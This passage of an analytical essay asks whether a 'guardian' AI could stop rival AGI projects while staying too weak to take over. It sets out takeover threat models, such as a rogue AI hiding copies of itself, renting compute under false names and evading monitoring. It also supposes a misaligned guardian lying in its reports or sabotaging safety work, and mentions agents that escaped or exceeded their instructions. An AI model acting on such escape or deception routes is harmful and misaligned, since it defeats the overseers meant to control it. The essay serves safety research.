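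| Persuading individuals | Unclear | Arguments tailored to each person | AI advisers, detection of manipulation |
| Physical | Depends on the situation | New weapons, drones with fewer limits | Surveillance, faster response, stronger infrastructure |

The advantage in biology helps only the rogue, because a guardian can't release a disease to close a laboratory, but a rogue AGI that doesn't need people might release one to kill them. The cyber estimate is more mixed, because automatic patching could help defenders a lot once they have installed it everywhere. But the guardian might have to fight before then, and OpenAI's escaped agents have already hacked other companies.

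The post adds a "single domain theorem", which holds that the whole defence fails if attackers can win in one domain and that win is enough for a takeover. This is true almost by definition. Suppose defenders have a 95% chance of holding each of six independent domains. If a rogue AI can try them all, the chance that every domain holds is about 74%. If the defenders then raise five of those chances to 99% but leave the sixth at 60%, a rogue that knows this will start with the sixth. It is harder to establish whether any domain is both that weak and enough for a takeover.

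Tyre tries to answer it by asking what would make it necessary to stop an AGI before it runs. The condition has this form:

(attack has the advantage or intelligence has the advantage) and (the weapon is cheap or quiet).

"Intelligence has the advantage" means that a small lead in intelligence makes up for a large shortage of resources. Tyre imagines two AIs commanding drone fleets, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other of 150, and asks how many extra drones the less intelligent AI would need. A modest guardian with most of the world's factories can defend the world against a cleverer rogue if it needs a tenth more drones, but probably can't if it needs a thousand times as many. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ between drones and hacking.

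The second half of the condition explains why attackers can have an advantage without everyone having to strike first. Nuclear weapons favour attack, but governments have limited their spread because they are hard to make. The spread of a weapon that cost a few hundred dollars and left no trace would be harder to limit.

Tyre thinks the condition probably holds, because an attacker can look for the one front where it does. A reader objected that the same reasoning would have predicted an easy Russian victory in Ukraine. German submarines also did terrible damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany still lost. Tyre replies that countries usually want to conquer rather than annihilate, and that wars with an obvious winner either never start or rarely last long enough to be remembered. The first point identifies a real difference, since an AGI might want to annihilate its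 opponents. The second explains why history is a poor guide, but it doesn't show that AGI would favour attack.

Whatever the balance is at first, Tyre expects each new generation of AI to change it, perhaps within months. A guardian that waits for its rivals must then win under conditions it can't foresee. If it moves first, it can choose how to attack. It might cut off a project's electricity, seize its chips or arrest its staff, and only one of these has to work. But it still has to stop every project, so if there are many rivals, they regain the attacker's advantage of needing only one success.

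### What the defenders have on their side

A rogue AGI starts with few resources it can use openly. The post on the offence-defence balance lists what a lawful defender may have, including money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Such a defender can ask every cloud company for its customer records, while a rogue trying to learn where the guardian runs has to do so secretly.

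Large AIs also need a lot of memory. A model with ten trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up ten terabytes. A machine with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so it would take at least sixteen of them to hold the model. A rogue AI could rent these machines under false names, and many chips are only lightly supervised. A version small enough to fit on a stolen laptop would probably be less capable.

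The defenders' head start may last if having to hide slows the rogue AGI's growth. Suppose the rogue starts with 1% of the defenders' computing power and secretly acquires chips fast enough to double its computing power every six months, while theirs doubles every year. It would take more than six and a half years to catch up. If Herd's hidden factories let it double every month, it would take about seven months. The defenders therefore have a very large advantage over an AGI that must rely on stolen computing power, but a fairly small one over an AGI that can secretly build its own industry.

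Growing also gives the rogue more chances to make a mistake. If a takeover requires twenty steps and each has an independent 10% chance of alerting someone, only about 12% of attempts get through unnoticed. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* illustrates this with a story in which an AI passes its safety tests, hides copies of its core processes in other systems and gains low-level access to control systems in warehouses. Monitoring picks up the pattern of these actions, and people shut the AI down. The story assumes that the AI's actions leave a pattern, which a cleverer AI would try to avoid.

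Gruetzemacher argues that people needn't outsmart a superintelligence if they build systems in advance around physical and mathematical limits that it can't get past. For example, they could give power plants an emergency shutdown that works only by hand, or build robots that need a cryptographic authorisation before they move. Such measures reduce the intelligence a guardian needs because they work even if the attacker is more intelligent than the people who designed them.

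*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* criticises a RAND paper that takes a similar approach. Some of the paper's safeguards have already failed against people, as when Stuxnet reached computers that had no internet connection. Cryptography fails if somebody persuades a guard to give up the password. The critic likes the paper's suggestion of requiring several people to agree before anyone can bypass a control. If the AI has a 30% chance of persuading each of four guards, its chance of persuading all four is less than 1%. This assumes the guards respond independently, but an argument that works on one may well work on the others.

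Even good security measures take years to install, and they protect only what exists now. They wouldn't stop a rogue AGI that invented a new kind of weapon. The critic also doubts that leaders will pay for these measures while so few people take the risk seriously.

### Could the guardian have stopped its own makers?

It seems that a guardian able to stop every comparable project could also have stopped the project that built it. A commenter on *AGI Ruin* used this to argue that any such guardian must be dangerous. Critch opposes pivotal acts, but in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he agrees with Yudkowsky that weakness can't be what makes an AI safe if it is powerful enough to prevent every other AGI.

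If a guardian AI can stop every project comparable to its makers' project, then it could also stop its makers' project, provided that the difficulty of stopping a project depends only on the project itself. In practice, the difficulty also depends on when the guardian acts, what access it has and who is helping it.

The guardian's makers were comparable to the rivals it stops only before they had a finished AGI. Stopping them then would have meant defeating people with computers. They now own the guardian, and may have other AIs watching it, so they are no longer comparable to the rivals. The symmetry between makers and rivals therefore shows that the guardian can beat a team like the one that built it, but not that it can beat another AGI.

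The symmetry can also break when a guardian needs other people's permission to act. A guardian that finds illegal clusters for the police relies on officers and judges to shut them down. If it turned against its makers, those officers would presumably refuse to help unless it deceived them. But a guardian that stops rivals by hacking could use the same ability against its makers. It might find them an easier target than strangers, because it already runs in their data centre and they may have given it the passwords. The argument is therefore a serious reason to worry about a guardian that hacks, but a much weaker reason to worry about one that works through other people.

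A commenter on Herd's post argued from a different symmetry. If the first AGI to attack wins, then a pivotal act must be feasible, because the attack would itself be a pivotal act. If a pivotal act is too hard, the attacker can't prevent new AGIs from replacing it either, so attacking first doesn't win. Herd replied that the act could be possible but still difficult and bloody, and that he worried about who would be willing to do it.

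That reply is right but incomplete, because a guardian also has to preserve what an attacker can destroy. An AGI with a few hidden factories might end all competition by starting a nuclear war, even if it couldn't protect a single city. A guardian with the same abilities would need a less destructive method, and finding one could take much more intelligence. It could avoid much of this extra difficulty by acting while its rivals were still people trying to build an AGI, if someone with the authority to stop them was willing to use it.

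## Whether numbers, speed and authority can replace greater intelligence

A guardian AI that acts early and has police support would mostly have to stop people and their computers. Perhaps it could do this through a large amount of competent but unexceptional work, much as a tax office catches people who are cleverer than its auditors. That depends on how much work AI can do, and on which parts of the job can be completed by adding more work.

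### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AIs no more capable than people could defeat all of humanity if they worked together. Bostrom and others had already described how a superintelligence might do this by inventing new weapons or manipulating everyone. Karnofsky thought the danger didn't depend on such powers, because AIs of ordinary human ability could come to outnumber people and control more resources.

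His estimate of their numbers relies on AI being far more expensive to train than to run. He took his figures from a report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. They assume that training the first AI to match people at intellectual work takes 10^30 FLOP, and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The computing power that trained the AI could therefore run it for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

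which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky pointed out that this is over a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and more than a hundred times the US armed forces with their reserves. If a copy cost ten times as much to run, as in the report's central estimate, the same computing power would support 30 million.

One commenter asked how a developer who had spent 99% of the budget on training could afford to run all these copies. Karnofsky replied that anyone who had raised the money for a speculative project could probably raise as much again once it had worked. Another commenter noted that an AI that has to keep learning on the job might keep using much of its training budget, leaving less for copies.

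Karnofsky compared the AIs to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. People could switch off their servers, so the AIs would first need premises that nobody could shut down. They might recruit human allies to rent buildings, or send a company fake results so that it believed its servers were doing their usual work. They could then earn money, buy more computers and develop weapons.

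### A guardian in the attacker's place

A government's guardian AI would start with most of what Karnofsky's AIs would have to steal. It would have legal data centres, a budget and officers who can enter buildings. If human-level AIs could overpower civilisation while in hiding, it seems they should also be able to police it with a government's help.

If Karnofsky is right that enough copies of a human-level AI could conquer the world, they could end every rival AGI project by doing so. But people want a guardian that leaves everyone else free to run their own lives, and Karnofsky's argument doesn't establish that human-level AIs could stop every rival project while preserving that freedom.

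The main difference between a guardian AI and a conqueror is that the guardian has to find an AGI project running on eight chips in a basement while the rest of the city carries on as normal. A conqueror can largely stop the project without finding it, by controlling the city's electricity and food supply. More soldiers usually help a conqueror win, but adding searchers doesn't help a guardian if none of them can recognise an AGI project.

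Karnofsky also supposes that AIs around the world join forces, including those that people were relying on for defence. One commenter doubted that they would, because even small differences between the goals of powerful AIs might break up an alliance. A guardian's copies would at least share an owner, but the guardian couldn't count on help from the AIs inside a rival's building, because they would be working for the rival.

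The rival could also run many copies of its AI, though probably fewer. A state with ten million chips has a thousand times the computing power of a hidden project with ten thousand, and it keeps this advantage even if both run the same open-weight model. A lead in chips can therefore make up for having no lead in intelligence when many copies can share the work.

Authority is harder to extend abroad, so a guardian with weak legal powers there needs more ability than it does at home. Inside its own borders, a government can order an electricity company to hand over meter readings, and a clerk can read them. To get the same readings from a hostile country, the government has to spy or hack, and both take skill.

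### Jobs that more workers can finish

The value of extra copies of the guardian AI depends on how much of a job they can share. An investigation into a company suspected of buying chips for a secret project might take 1,000 hours. Of these, 940 go on reading invoices, shipping records and emails, which any number of readers can share. Another 50 go on following a trail in which each step depends on the last. For the remaining ten, the investigators wait for a judge to sign a warrant.

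| Guardian | Reading | Following the trail | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy at human speed | 940 hours | 50 hours | 10 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 1,000 copies at human speed | 1 hour | 50 hours | 10 hours | 61 hours |
| 1,000 copies at ten times human speed | 6 minutes | 5 hours | 10 hours | 15 hours |
| The same copies with a warrant in advance | 6 minutes | 5 hours | None | 5 hours |

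Running a thousand copies of the guardian saves most of the time that copying can save, and running a million would save less than one more hour. After that, only faster thinking helps, and once the guardian thinks faster, only a faster court does. Together, these changes cut six weeks of continuous work to an afternoon without making the guardian more intelligent.

Watching known sites is similar. If a treaty allows big data centres to operate under supervision, somebody has to monitor the camera feeds and power readings day and night. Checking code is partly like this, since a large project may have millions of lines, most of them routine. A thousand competent readers could read them quickly and pass the strange parts to specialists.

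Numbers, speed and authority may not be enough to recognise unfamiliar threats. If half of recent algorithmic advances needed as little computing as Scher found, the important change could be twenty lines long and use a method no reviewer has seen before. Recognising that it makes training a hundred times cheaper might take nearly as much insight as inventing it. Detecting a small cluster that gives off no signal anyone knows how to measure might take similar insight.

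More copies can help with such problems, but only if the AI is capable of thinking of the solution. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of thinking of a new detector, a million copies have a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and 300 million copies will almost certainly succeed. But if there is a 50% chance that this kind of AI cannot think of it at all, no number of copies can raise the chance of success above 50%. Copies of one model also tend to try the same things, so a million of them may amount to far fewer independent attempts.

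It is hard to know in advance which problems are out of reach. AI has found proofs that mathematicians had sought for more than a century, and a computer can check a proof as soon as one copy finds it. But a guardian that guesses where a cluster is hidden learns whether it was right only after somebody searches the building. Three hundred million copies could produce more plausible addresses than the police could visit.

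### Persuasion by sheer quantity

Ngo suggests that an AI might persuade key decision-makers to restrict AI. There is more direct evidence for this than for any other candidate act. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again.

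AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did. It also beat the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points and 56 elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. Forty-three of them returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it still beat them by about four points.

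Hackenburg and colleagues then slowed the AI down. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the AI had to write at the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups, those that made more claims persuaded people more. So the AI's advantage came mainly from saying more in the same time.

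This is good evidence that quantity can replace greater skill, at least when strangers chat by text. It's less clear that quantity would persuade a minister. The people in the study could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, but a minister has advisers who can check them. In a meeting, everyone talks at human speed, which limits how many claims an AI could make. Opponents of a treaty could also use their own AI to produce just as many claims for the other side.

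The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later. This may not matter for an act that needs a single signature, such as a treaty, which stays in force after the enthusiasm has gone. But a moratorium that parliaments must renew every year would need the persuasion to keep working.

AI also persuaded people to donate an average of 21 pence more of a £1 study bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers who had worked for a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by 7 pence. Giving away a few pence of a bonus is a much smaller step than voting to close a profitable industry. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

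Somebody might instead try to secretly persuade the public by instructing a popular chatbot to argue for restrictions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something close to this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and let 3,160 American voters get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, it argued against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary version and had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

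The secret campaign moved support for a specific basic income proposal by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, compared with 21 points for the open conversation. Despite efforts to create more openings, 40% of the people in the secret group never encountered the argument. Even those who did moved little, perhaps because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained discussion. People in the secret group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

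Extra copies would not have helped this campaign, because it was limited by people's attention, and a chatbot can't get more of that without becoming conspicuous. Velez and colleagues gave the model restrained instructions and did not retrain it to be more persuasive, so a determined company might do better. However, users could expose the company's campaign by comparing its chatbot's answers with another chatbot's.

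*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people. A guardian might use such persuasion to change a country's policy, but Velez and colleagues think these experiments overstate its effect elsewhere, because they guarantee that the persuasive conversation takes place. Openly persuading decision-makers looks more promising for a guardian, because its owners need to reach perhaps a few hundred of them and can ask them to sit down for a long briefing. However, nobody has tested AI persuasion on people like that.

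### Robots and police officers

Goertzel's nanny was to control a huge number of robots, which would let it act when people couldn't or wouldn't. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 described a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the matching containers. It succeeded 96% of the time, but Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line was moving.

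An error rate of 4% is tolerable when a worker can pick up a dropped bracket. If a raid needed twenty actions of similar difficulty in a row, with no second attempts, the robot would complete about 44% of raids. It did worse on other tasks. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), it closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, took down a hanging mug in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. The previous model never completed the toolbox or dustpan task.

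General-purpose language models can now also control robots. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints in ten household and industrial tasks. It practised each task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with only the notes and code it had written. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

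The models' performance varied greatly between tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every attempt, and GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at the toy piano. But the models put only five dishes in the rack in a combined 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, and none finished an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine. Removing chips from a server without damaging them is probably more like loading a dishwasher than playing a toy piano.

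The practice notes matter for a guardian with many robots because they can be copied. Each scored attempt started from a copy of the same files, so what the model learned in five practice attempts was available in all ten scored ones. A guardian could teach one robot to open a particular kind of server cabinet and copy the lesson to 100,000 others overnight, whereas human police forces have to train every officer separately.

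These weaknesses may not last. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the relative ability of the best robot-control system grew more than ninefold in three months, after growing 2.4-fold in the previous year. On five benchmarks the company has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%. If this pace continues, Playground expects the best system to complete 90% of the hardest tasks in one prominent test of real robots by late 2027. But three months is a short period to project from, and robots are still slow.

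A government's guardian AI hardly needs robots, because police officers can already climb stairs and unplug computers. Robots would matter if there were too many sites for the police to cover, or if the guardian had to act where no officer would help it. In the second case, better robots would also remove one of the main checks on the guardian, officers' ability to refuse.

A rival project's staff might try to talk the robots out of stopping it. Google DeepMind published several hundred prompts that look like normal requests but are designed to get robots past their safety limits. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon, a different model from the one in the factory, resisted 99.5% of them, up from 82% for an older robotics model. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of working, staff who made 500 attempts would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

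### Long investigations and software flaws

A guardian would also have to work on one case for weeks without losing track, and small errors add up quickly over that time. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will get through 200 steps without a mistake only about 13% of the time. If a second copy checks every step and catches nine errors out of ten, the figure rises to 82%. Extra copies can therefore replace ability here too, and this check uses only twice as much computing.

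The calculation assumes that the two copies make different mistakes. Two copies of one model would probably misread the same ambiguous invoice in the same way, so the real improvement would be smaller. A model from another developer would be a better checker even if it were slightly less capable, just as an outside auditor may notice problems that a more talented colleague has got used to.

Finding software flaws is unusually well suited to many copies of an AI, because they can divide up the code and each can test whether a suspected flaw is real. Anthropic's Mythos model showed that AI is already formidable at this, which matters for any plan in which the guardian breaks into rival projects to inspect or disable them.

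To break into a rival's network, the guardian needs flaws that the rival has missed. Suppose the network has 100 flaws. The rival's AI finds 80, which its staff fix, while the guardian's AI can find 90. If the two AIs search independently, the guardian has about 18 flaws left to use. If the weaker AI finds only flaws that the stronger one would also find, the guardian has 10. Either is plenty, since one serious flaw may be enough to get in. A modest lead could therefore be decisive, provided that the flaws are of similar value and the rival hasn't limited the damage each can do.

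A lead in hacking would not be enough to reach a cluster with no connection to the outside world. A hacker would have to find out which building housed the cluster, then get someone to carry the attack inside, as happened with Stuxnet. A guardian with legal authority could send an inspector instead of exploiting a software flaw.

### Opponents who rehearse

None of these experiments measured how well an AI finds or stops people who are trying to hide an AI project. Nobody coached the voters to resist persuasion or moved the brackets at Mercedes-Benz to confuse the robot. Averages from such tests can be a poor guide to how an AI would perform against an opponent. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 61% of the time across ten tasks, but an opponent who could choose the task would always choose one it did badly, such as laundry.

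A rival might also be able to practise evading detection. If a government inspects satellite images and power readings with a model that anyone can download, a rival can run the same model privately and test disguises until one passes. If each disguise has an independent 2% chance of fooling the model, a rival that tries 200 has a 98% chance of finding at least one that works. That disguise will probably fool all 300 million copies of the model, whereas human inspectors notice different things, so one may catch what another misses.

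A more intelligent model would be harder to fool, whereas adding copies of the existing model would not help. But a government has easier ways to guard against deception than building a more intelligent model. It could keep its model private, change it often, and have several unrelated models examine the same evidence, so that a disguise a rival had tested successfully on its own models might fail against the government's. It could also offer rewards to informants, such as an electrician who wired the rival's building.

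## Whether an AI strong enough for the task could still be safe

A government could make its guardian more intelligent until no rival could fool it, but a sufficiently intelligent guardian with the wrong goals could overpower the government. Safety therefore depends partly on the minimum capability the job requires. If an AI can stop every rival while still too weak to take over, its owners can risk using it even if they have failed to give it the goals they intended. Otherwise, they have to solve alignment before using it, while their rivals continue developing AGI.

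### The gap between useful and dangerous

Let c* again be the least capability a guardian needs, and let c_danger be the least capability at which a misaligned AI would have a realistic chance of overpowering humanity. Then

gap = c_danger − c*.

If stopping every rival AGI project takes less capability than taking over, an AI between those two levels could do the job and would be passively safe, at least in the sense that it couldn't take over. Otherwise, any AI able to do the job would be dangerous with the wrong goals, so its makers would have to align it first.

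A safe guardian could still be possible if the gap is negative. People might be able to give good goals to an AI that would be deadly with bad ones, in which case c_control, the greatest capability that people can control, would be higher than c_danger. Yudkowsky describes this situation in point 9 of *AGI Ruin*. He expects any AI that performs a pivotal act to be able to kill everyone, and compares it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless people actively maintain the design features that prevent it.

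Both levels can move. Better security raises c_danger, because a misaligned AI then needs more skill to take over, and cleverer rivals raise c*.

### Red cars and blue cars

Point 8 of *AGI Ruin* gives a reason to doubt that the gap is positive. When developers train an AI to solve a problem, the methods that training finds most easily also tend to solve problems the developers never had in mind. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI trained to drive red cars very well, which could also drive blue cars because colour makes no difference to driving. Its developers might get it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to.

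The comparison works only if stopping rivals is nearly as similar to taking over the world as driving a car of one colour is to driving a car of another. In Ngo and Yudkowsky's 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky drew his evidence for this mainly from human evolution. Our ancestors had more children if they were good at chipping flint and outwitting each other, and the genes behind those skills later enabled people to build nuclear power stations. Humans can also design cars, although they have a brain region for vision and none for car design.

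Suppose a guardian needs a score of 100 at finding and stopping rivals, and an AI becomes dangerous when its skill at gaining power reaches 80. If each point of the useful skill brings r points of the dangerous one, the guardian's skill at gaining power will be 100r, so it is passively safe only if r is below 0.8. Yudkowsky's comparison puts r close to 1. For chess programs, r is about zero, because they play far better than any human but can't seize power.

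Yudkowsky accepts that the two skills could be separated in principle. He told Ngo that an AI could be able to drive red cars but not blue ones, but that the first red-car driver produced by training will probably be able to drive both. Developers might learn to build one that can't drive blue cars if they had enough time, but he doubts they will.

Ngo suggested keeping the dangerous skill low by training an AI to run experiments lasting hours or days, so that it became very good at them but lost track of what it was doing after a week or a month. Yudkowsky counts limits on an AI's memory among the obvious precautions, but he doesn't think such precautions are enough. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words), could handle about 4,000. If an AI exceeded a limit on working time by the same factor, one that had practised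 only on one-week tasks could stay on course for ten weeks, which is long enough to investigate a rival thoroughly and also to carry out a fairly elaborate deception.

### Plans that can steer history

Soares, who moderated the conversation, argued in his notes on it that the danger doesn't depend on how the AI works inside. Saving the world seems to take a long series of clever actions that force history into a narrow range of outcomes. If it didn't, people could already start doing it. A plan that achieves this has to survive surprises, so it must include ways to notice and get around obstacles.

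His example is a start-up plan that succeeds almost every time someone follows it. It would have to explain how to recognise and respond to any competitor, perhaps with superhumanly good methods for finding competitors' psychological weak points. Such a plan would be frightening even if it didn't come from an AI. The ability to pursue a goal reliably also doesn't determine what the goal is, so people could know that a plan would work without knowing what it would achieve.

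Soares compares an effective plan to a laser that refocuses itself in fog and redirects itself when it hits a mirror. In this comparison, shutting down an AI scatters the beam, and changing its goals puts a mirror in the way. The makers of a guardian want it to overcome every obstacle except their own attempts to shut it down or change its goals. Soares calls something like that "a very unnatural sort of object".

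Letting people carry out the plan doesn't remove the problem. Ngo described an AI that only writes plans for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that it would be noticeably less dangerous, but pointed out that anyone could give it the real world as its next hypothetical. Ngo then asked whether training could produce an AI that spent 99% of its time on the actual problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI designing nanosystems would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. At 1% of their time, a thousand copies of a researcher running at a thousand times human speed would spend 10,000 researcher-years on that question every year.

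How far Soares's argument applies to a guardian depends on how many obstacles the guardian has to overcome itself. An AI that had to burn every GPU on Earth against the wishes of every government would have to overcome almost any obstacle. An AI that reads shipping records for an inspectorate has far fewer to overcome, because inspectors, judges and diplomats deal with most of what goes wrong. The enforcement system as a whole still has to pursue its goal for decades, so there is reason to worry about what that goal is. But people can argue with the system's officials, vote out the politicians above them, and see at least some of what both are doing.

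Soares guessed that Ngo understood the argument and perhaps accepted it, but thought people could save the world with less powerful plans. If so, they disagreed mainly about c*.

### Understanding before power

Ngo thinks AIs will probably be strongly superhuman at understanding the world, and at work such as alignment research, before they are strongly superhuman at seeking power. He thinks humans are a poor guide to this because our ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment and compete with each other, so evolution optimised their brains for seeking power and hardly at all for science. Developers can instead reward an AI for answering scientific questions and give it little practice at seeking power.

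Yudkowsky agreed, "in a certain broad sense", that an AI as good as Einstein at science should be easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. But he thought Ngo would overestimate the difference until Ngo knew what the two abilities have in common. Ngo replied that people who don't know how different abilities work also tend to make the opposite mistake and lump them together. Yudkowsky accepted this too, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be more inclined to assume that anything able to see can also hear. In the model above, people may guess r too low or too high, and neither man had a way to measure it.

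In Ngo and Yudkowsky's written follow-up later that month, Ngo pointed out that AI had mastered chess, Go and protein folding with far less generality than people had expected. He expected this trend to continue until AIs were superhuman at many kinds of scientific research. He also argued that chimpanzees fall so far short of humans mainly because evolution never shaped their intelligence for skills like science. Beth Barnes, another participant, doubted that this helps his case, because she found it plausible that predicting the world and influencing it are much more alike than doing science and surviving among chimpanzees. Her objection is serious for a guardian, because an AI that can predict how a minister will react to each of a hundred possible warnings can already pick the one that will produce a particular reaction.

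If people do the stopping, finding hidden projects mostly requires understanding the world. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if "supreme acts of pattern recognition" were enough for a pivotal act, they would instantly become the main direction of research. An AI that picked out secret computing clusters from satellite images and left the rest to the police would come close to needing only pattern recognition. But once its opponents began disguising their clusters, it would have to work out what they expected it to look for, and it would be learning to outwit people.

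Ngo put more weight on alignment research, which would raise c_control and so let developers safely build a stronger guardian. The research takes time and wouldn't itself stop a rival, so somebody else has to hold the rivals back in the meantime.

Yudkowsky thought Ngo had the order of danger backwards. An AI that solved alignment would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail, and he considered both more dangerous than designing nanosystems. He also thought science in general was harder to make safe than mathematics, because people have to understand and judge the results, and the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments to test them. Ngo thought these requirements came in degrees. An AI could, for example, study results from a particle collider that it had neither built nor run. Yudkowsky granted that this might be less dangerous than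 active science, but he knew of no pivotal act that could be done with such analysis alone.

### Carlsmith's sweet spot

Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes a range of AI capability that resembles a positive gap. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, calls it the "sweet spot". AIs in this range are capable enough to radically improve how well civilisation handles the alignment problem, but have no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Like Christiano, he thinks many separate improvements could achieve the purpose of a pivotal act.

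Several of the uses Carlsmith lists are parts of a guardian's job. AIs could help develop monitoring devices built into chips, inspections that don't reveal secrets, and cyberattacks that shut down dangerous projects. Each use may require a different level of capability. He suggests, for instance, that AIs might be able to help with international coordination before they can help with alignment research.

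Precautions can also widen the range of capability in which a guardian is strong enough for the task but too weak to take over. Suppose a guardian needs a capability of 110 and a misaligned AI becomes dangerous at 100, so that no guardian is passively safe. If better security raises the dangerous level to 120, a guardian at 115 meets both conditions. This works if the guardian relies on inspectors, but if it stops rivals by hacking them, the same security may raise the capability it needs to 130.

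Developers might pass through the sweet spot too quickly to benefit from it. If crossing it would take a year at the ordinary pace of progress, and AI makes research four times faster, they will have three months. Carlsmith suggests that if developers can only slow down for a limited time, it may be best to do so in the sweet spot, where AIs can make good use of the extra time. He admits that people have reason to distrust a plan to race toward danger and slow down only at the last moment. Earlier pauses might also make later ones easier by giving everyone practice.

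A guardian that stopped every rival project would leave its owners with less reason to build anything stronger. But they would have to stop improving it at about the moment it became capable enough to do this, and they might not recognise that moment.

Carlsmith doesn't assume that the sweet spot exists, since AIs may become dangerous at or before the capability level that makes them very useful. He calls the capability range above the dangerous level the "spicy zone", where AIs could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. Yudkowsky's guardian would be far into this zone, where the risk grows as takeover becomes easier or requires fewer AIs and less coordination.

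Even AIs in the sweet spot might not do what people want. Carlsmith worries that people won't be able to judge the AIs' work well enough, and that power-seeking AIs will sabotage safety work especially. A misaligned guardian too weak to take over by itself could still ignore a rival whose AGI might share its goals. If it lied about one of the 10,000 sites it checked, its reports would be 99.99% accurate but might still lead to catastrophe. Today's leading agents can do long and difficult jobs, but they make mistakes and sometimes go well beyond their instructions, as OpenAI's escaped agents did.

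A commenter on *AI for AI safety* objected that Carlsmith's picture makes safety depend too much on capability. The most capable AI that a company could deploy safely if it did everything right may be far more capable than any it could deploy safely in practice, because large organisations coordinate badly. The commenter also asked whose safe level of capability Carlsmith meant, since each developer has a different one. A model might be safe with an inspectorate that isolates it and checks its reports but dangerous at a start-up that gives it the company passwords.

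### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

Yudkowsky could most easily imagine superhuman ability without the danger in mathematics. He told Ngo that if a proof could have saved the world, building an AI to produce it "would be a lot easier", and that the AI would never have to explain the proof to anyone. In the follow-up he wrote that he was "pretty fine" with AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended. He was less comfortable with AI designing nanomachinery, and said it was no coincidence that only the nanomachinery had "a path to pivotal impact".

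Claude and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026 tested part of this. They released it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how people confirmed the proof within about a day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and two independent tools confirmed that the proof established this statement. Several separate programs then accepted the proof. They worked from an inert copy, so malicious code in the original could not have interfered.

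In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports another check, which covered all 175,187 files and found no errors. The next day he posted a 265-page draft guide to the proof, but the guide still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove. People could therefore be certain of the proof without trusting Claude, even before they could follow it.

This supports Ngo's claim that AIs can become superhuman in a demanding intellectual field before they can take over the world. It is much weaker evidence that developers can confine such ability to one field. Yudkowsky imagined a shallow system that knew only mathematics, but Claude is a general model. Rubinstein ran his check with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and wrote his guide with help from Claude and AIs from two other companies. Anthropic achieved superhuman ability in mathematics by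 building a model that also programs and writes, much as the red-car comparison would suggest.

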